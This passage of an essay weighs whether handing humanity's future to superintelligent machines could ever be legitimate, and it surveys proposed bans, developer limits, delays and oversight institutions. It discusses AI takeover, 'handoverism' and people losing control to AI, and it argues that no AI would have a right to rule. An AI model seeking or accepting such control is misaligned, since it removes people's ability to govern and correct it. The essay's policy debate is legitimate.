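Industrialisation changed nearly everything about how people live without most of them having a vote on it, and few of us wish it undone. The British Parliament voted on a good deal of it, since canals, railways and the enclosure of common land usually needed an act, but only a small minority of men, and no women, could vote for Parliament. When textile workers smashed the machines that were depriving them of their living, Parliament made this a capital offence in 1812. A critic of succession can say that the process was illegitimate, and that our being richer today doesn't make it fair to the people it hurt.

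Industrialisation also left people who could correct some of its harms. In 1833 Parliament barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, and workers later won and used the vote. If people kept the same power to correct a handover to machines, most of the objection to it would disappear, but they couldn't correct a handover that led to their extinction.

Keeping things as they are is also a choice that nobody voted for. About 60 million people die every year, and if superintelligent machines could cure the diseases of old age, some of those people would die because of a long ban. The usual reply is that waiting keeps both options open, while replacement closes one of them. That holds for humanity as a whole, but not for a man of 80, who would probably die before a long ban ended. He has a real grievance, and he should probably be free to take large risks with his own life,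 from untested drugs to Moravec's surgeon, but that doesn't entitle him to risk everyone else's. Opponents of superintelligence also think that narrower AI tools could find many of the cures, although nobody knows how many.

Another objection is that machine minds have no vote, even though they have more at stake than anyone if they could be as happy as Shulman and Bostrom think. But future humans also have interests and no vote. Since 2015, Welsh law has provided for a commissioner for future generations, who can criticise ministers but can't outvote them. A country could appoint someone to speak for future machines in much the same way.

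Nobody wrongs a machine by not building it. If conscious machines did exist, they would have a claim that people would have to consider, but creating them wouldn't entitle their makers to authority over the rest of us. Similarly, a landlord who wins a tenants' vote by moving relatives into the building the night before hasn't won fairly, even though the relatives now need somewhere to live.

Perhaps nobody is deciding humanity's future. Dean Ball, who leads strategic futures at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard in October 2026 that the AI industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force behind society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share the intuition "that it is inevitable", but don't agree that it is good,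 and he urged his listeners to reject the consensus. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball makes clear that he was speaking for himself and not for OpenAI.

An engineer at one of the big AI companies told Teslo much the same thing. He said rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but he couldn't see any other option once superintelligence arrived, and it was still better than everyone dying. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, thinks organisations end up hastening the machine future, whatever they first set out to do. On this account, the machine future comes from many companies keeping up with each other, and there is no usurper to blame. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

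AI companies may need an outside authority to stop them all at once, as the cod fishermen of Newfoundland did. The fishermen never decided to destroy the cod, but each crew had good reason to keep fishing as long as the others did. When the Canadian government finally closed the fishery in 1992, hardly any cod were left, and some 30,000 people lost their work. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Teslo, who says that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. If so, competition is a reason to create a legitimate authority and doesn't excuse anyone from needing one.

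### Proposals

On 22 October 2025, a group that included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon called for a ban on superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, which also requires "strong public buy-in". This second condition concerns legitimacy and would still apply if engineers solved every safety problem.

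The signatories didn't specify how strong public support must be or which public has to give it. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, complained that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether this was OK, and added, "We did". But the institute had polled Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity. People answering a poll can also only react to a plan somebody else has drawn up. The statement explains why developers should stop much better than how anyone could later permit them to resume.

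Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed something looser on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, to be relaxed as safety methods improve and as people become more capable themselves. They have a good reason, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to promise the same. Such a promise would be worth having, but if only the companies made it, the people it protected would have no part in setting the limits or deciding when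 to relax them.

Amodei called for a "speed limit" on the same day. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), discuss a longer delay called the "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself reasonably safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future is worth having. It would put off irreversible choices until it had done so.

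A long reflection gives more weight to the first premise than any other proposal does. But somebody would have to stop every government and company from going ahead in the meantime. An organisation strong enough to do that for 300 years would be hard to remove, and might not want to give up its power. The man of 80 would not benefit from the wait. MacAskill thinks a long reflection is unlikely to happen, and treats it as an ideal that we should get as close to as we can.

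Samuel's Vox article suggests letting change go ahead in small steps that people can reverse, with protection for minorities who don't want it. This would protect the losers of the referendum and give some help to the worker who refuses the implant. But small steps can add up to something nobody can reverse. Any town can close one road to cars, but after 80 years of building suburbs and closing railway stations, most towns can't do without cars. Somebody would have to check where the steps were leading as well as each step.

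Hendrycks wants the American government to intervene. In AI Frontiers, he argues that it would be "profoundly undemocratic" to let a worldview that most of the public rejects guide AI. The companies now depend on the talents of the utilitarians he distrusts, but he thinks that once AI can do more of the research, the government will have a chance to block the utilitarians' influence on the public's behalf.

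Hendrycks is right that the public has a stake in what these people do with their power. But screening engineers for their moral philosophy would resemble the loyalty oaths that American universities demanded of professors around 1950. Rawls expected free people to hold many different doctrines, and utilitarianism is a respectable one. A government could instead control what companies release, whatever their employees believe, which would also cover accelerationists and people who are merely careless. His timing is also risky, because a government that waited until AI could do AI research would take charge of the most powerful technology in the world just when it needed the cooperation of the fewest people. The American government also can't speak for the 96% of humanity who live outside the United States.

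The philosopher Matthew Adelstein would hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs". According to Hendrycks, Adelstein expects such AIs to be right about important moral questions more often than people are, which would make a nearly ideal world more likely. Many utilitarians also fear lock-in, where people who insist on staying in charge could make their own moral mistakes permanent. That fear deserves a serious answer, because people have been confidently wrong about slavery and much else.

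Estlund's point still applies, because an AI that is right about ethics is in the same position as the doctor with the transfusion. People would also have to agree on which AI was right, and they have no list of correct answers to check it against. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that a godlike AI was benevolent. Alexander's proposal also depends heavily on who has to be satisfied. If it is the company's own safety team, everyone else has to trust that team's judgment.

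A weaker version of Adelstein's idea could be legitimate. Since 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates because Parliament thought it would do so better than ministers, and Parliament can take the power back. Voters could give reflective AIs a job on the same terms. They could also ask the AIs only for advice, which would provide most of the benefit of the AIs' wisdom if people sometimes took it.

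Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has written that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover", but he was comparing AI with a single human dictator. He may be right, since a kind AI could rule better than a cruel dictator, but neither would have any right to rule.

Teslo defends self-determination even against people who want humanity to survive. She thinks "handoverism", in which an AI directs the future and looks after us, is alarmingly common among them, and Williams reports her estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would consent to it. Her argument applies even if the machines are neither cruel nor dull, because people who live comfortably can still want to choose their own future.

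Self-government could also weaken without a handover of power to AI, because elections might change little if nobody understood the decisions being made. Amodei says that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and he distinguishes between letting AI govern and letting it finish a particular task, such as designing a cancer drug. The distinction is harder to draw when AI drafts a national budget that no minister can follow. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

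Mowshowitz thinks the companies know that people don't want a handover, but that they have nothing better to offer. The alternatives he has seen are either worse or too unstable to last. He knows of only one plan that avoids a handover and isn't at least as doomed, which is not to build superintelligent AI.

That would take an authority able to stop everyone, and none exists yet. When Pope Leo spoke to AI scientists in October 2026, he said that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that people need institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. The existing institutions aren't very representative. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and many of the governments that vote there never won a free election. It would be absurd for such a body to decide to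 end humanity. It might still be representative enough to forbid companies from doing so, because governments that regret a ban can lift it later.
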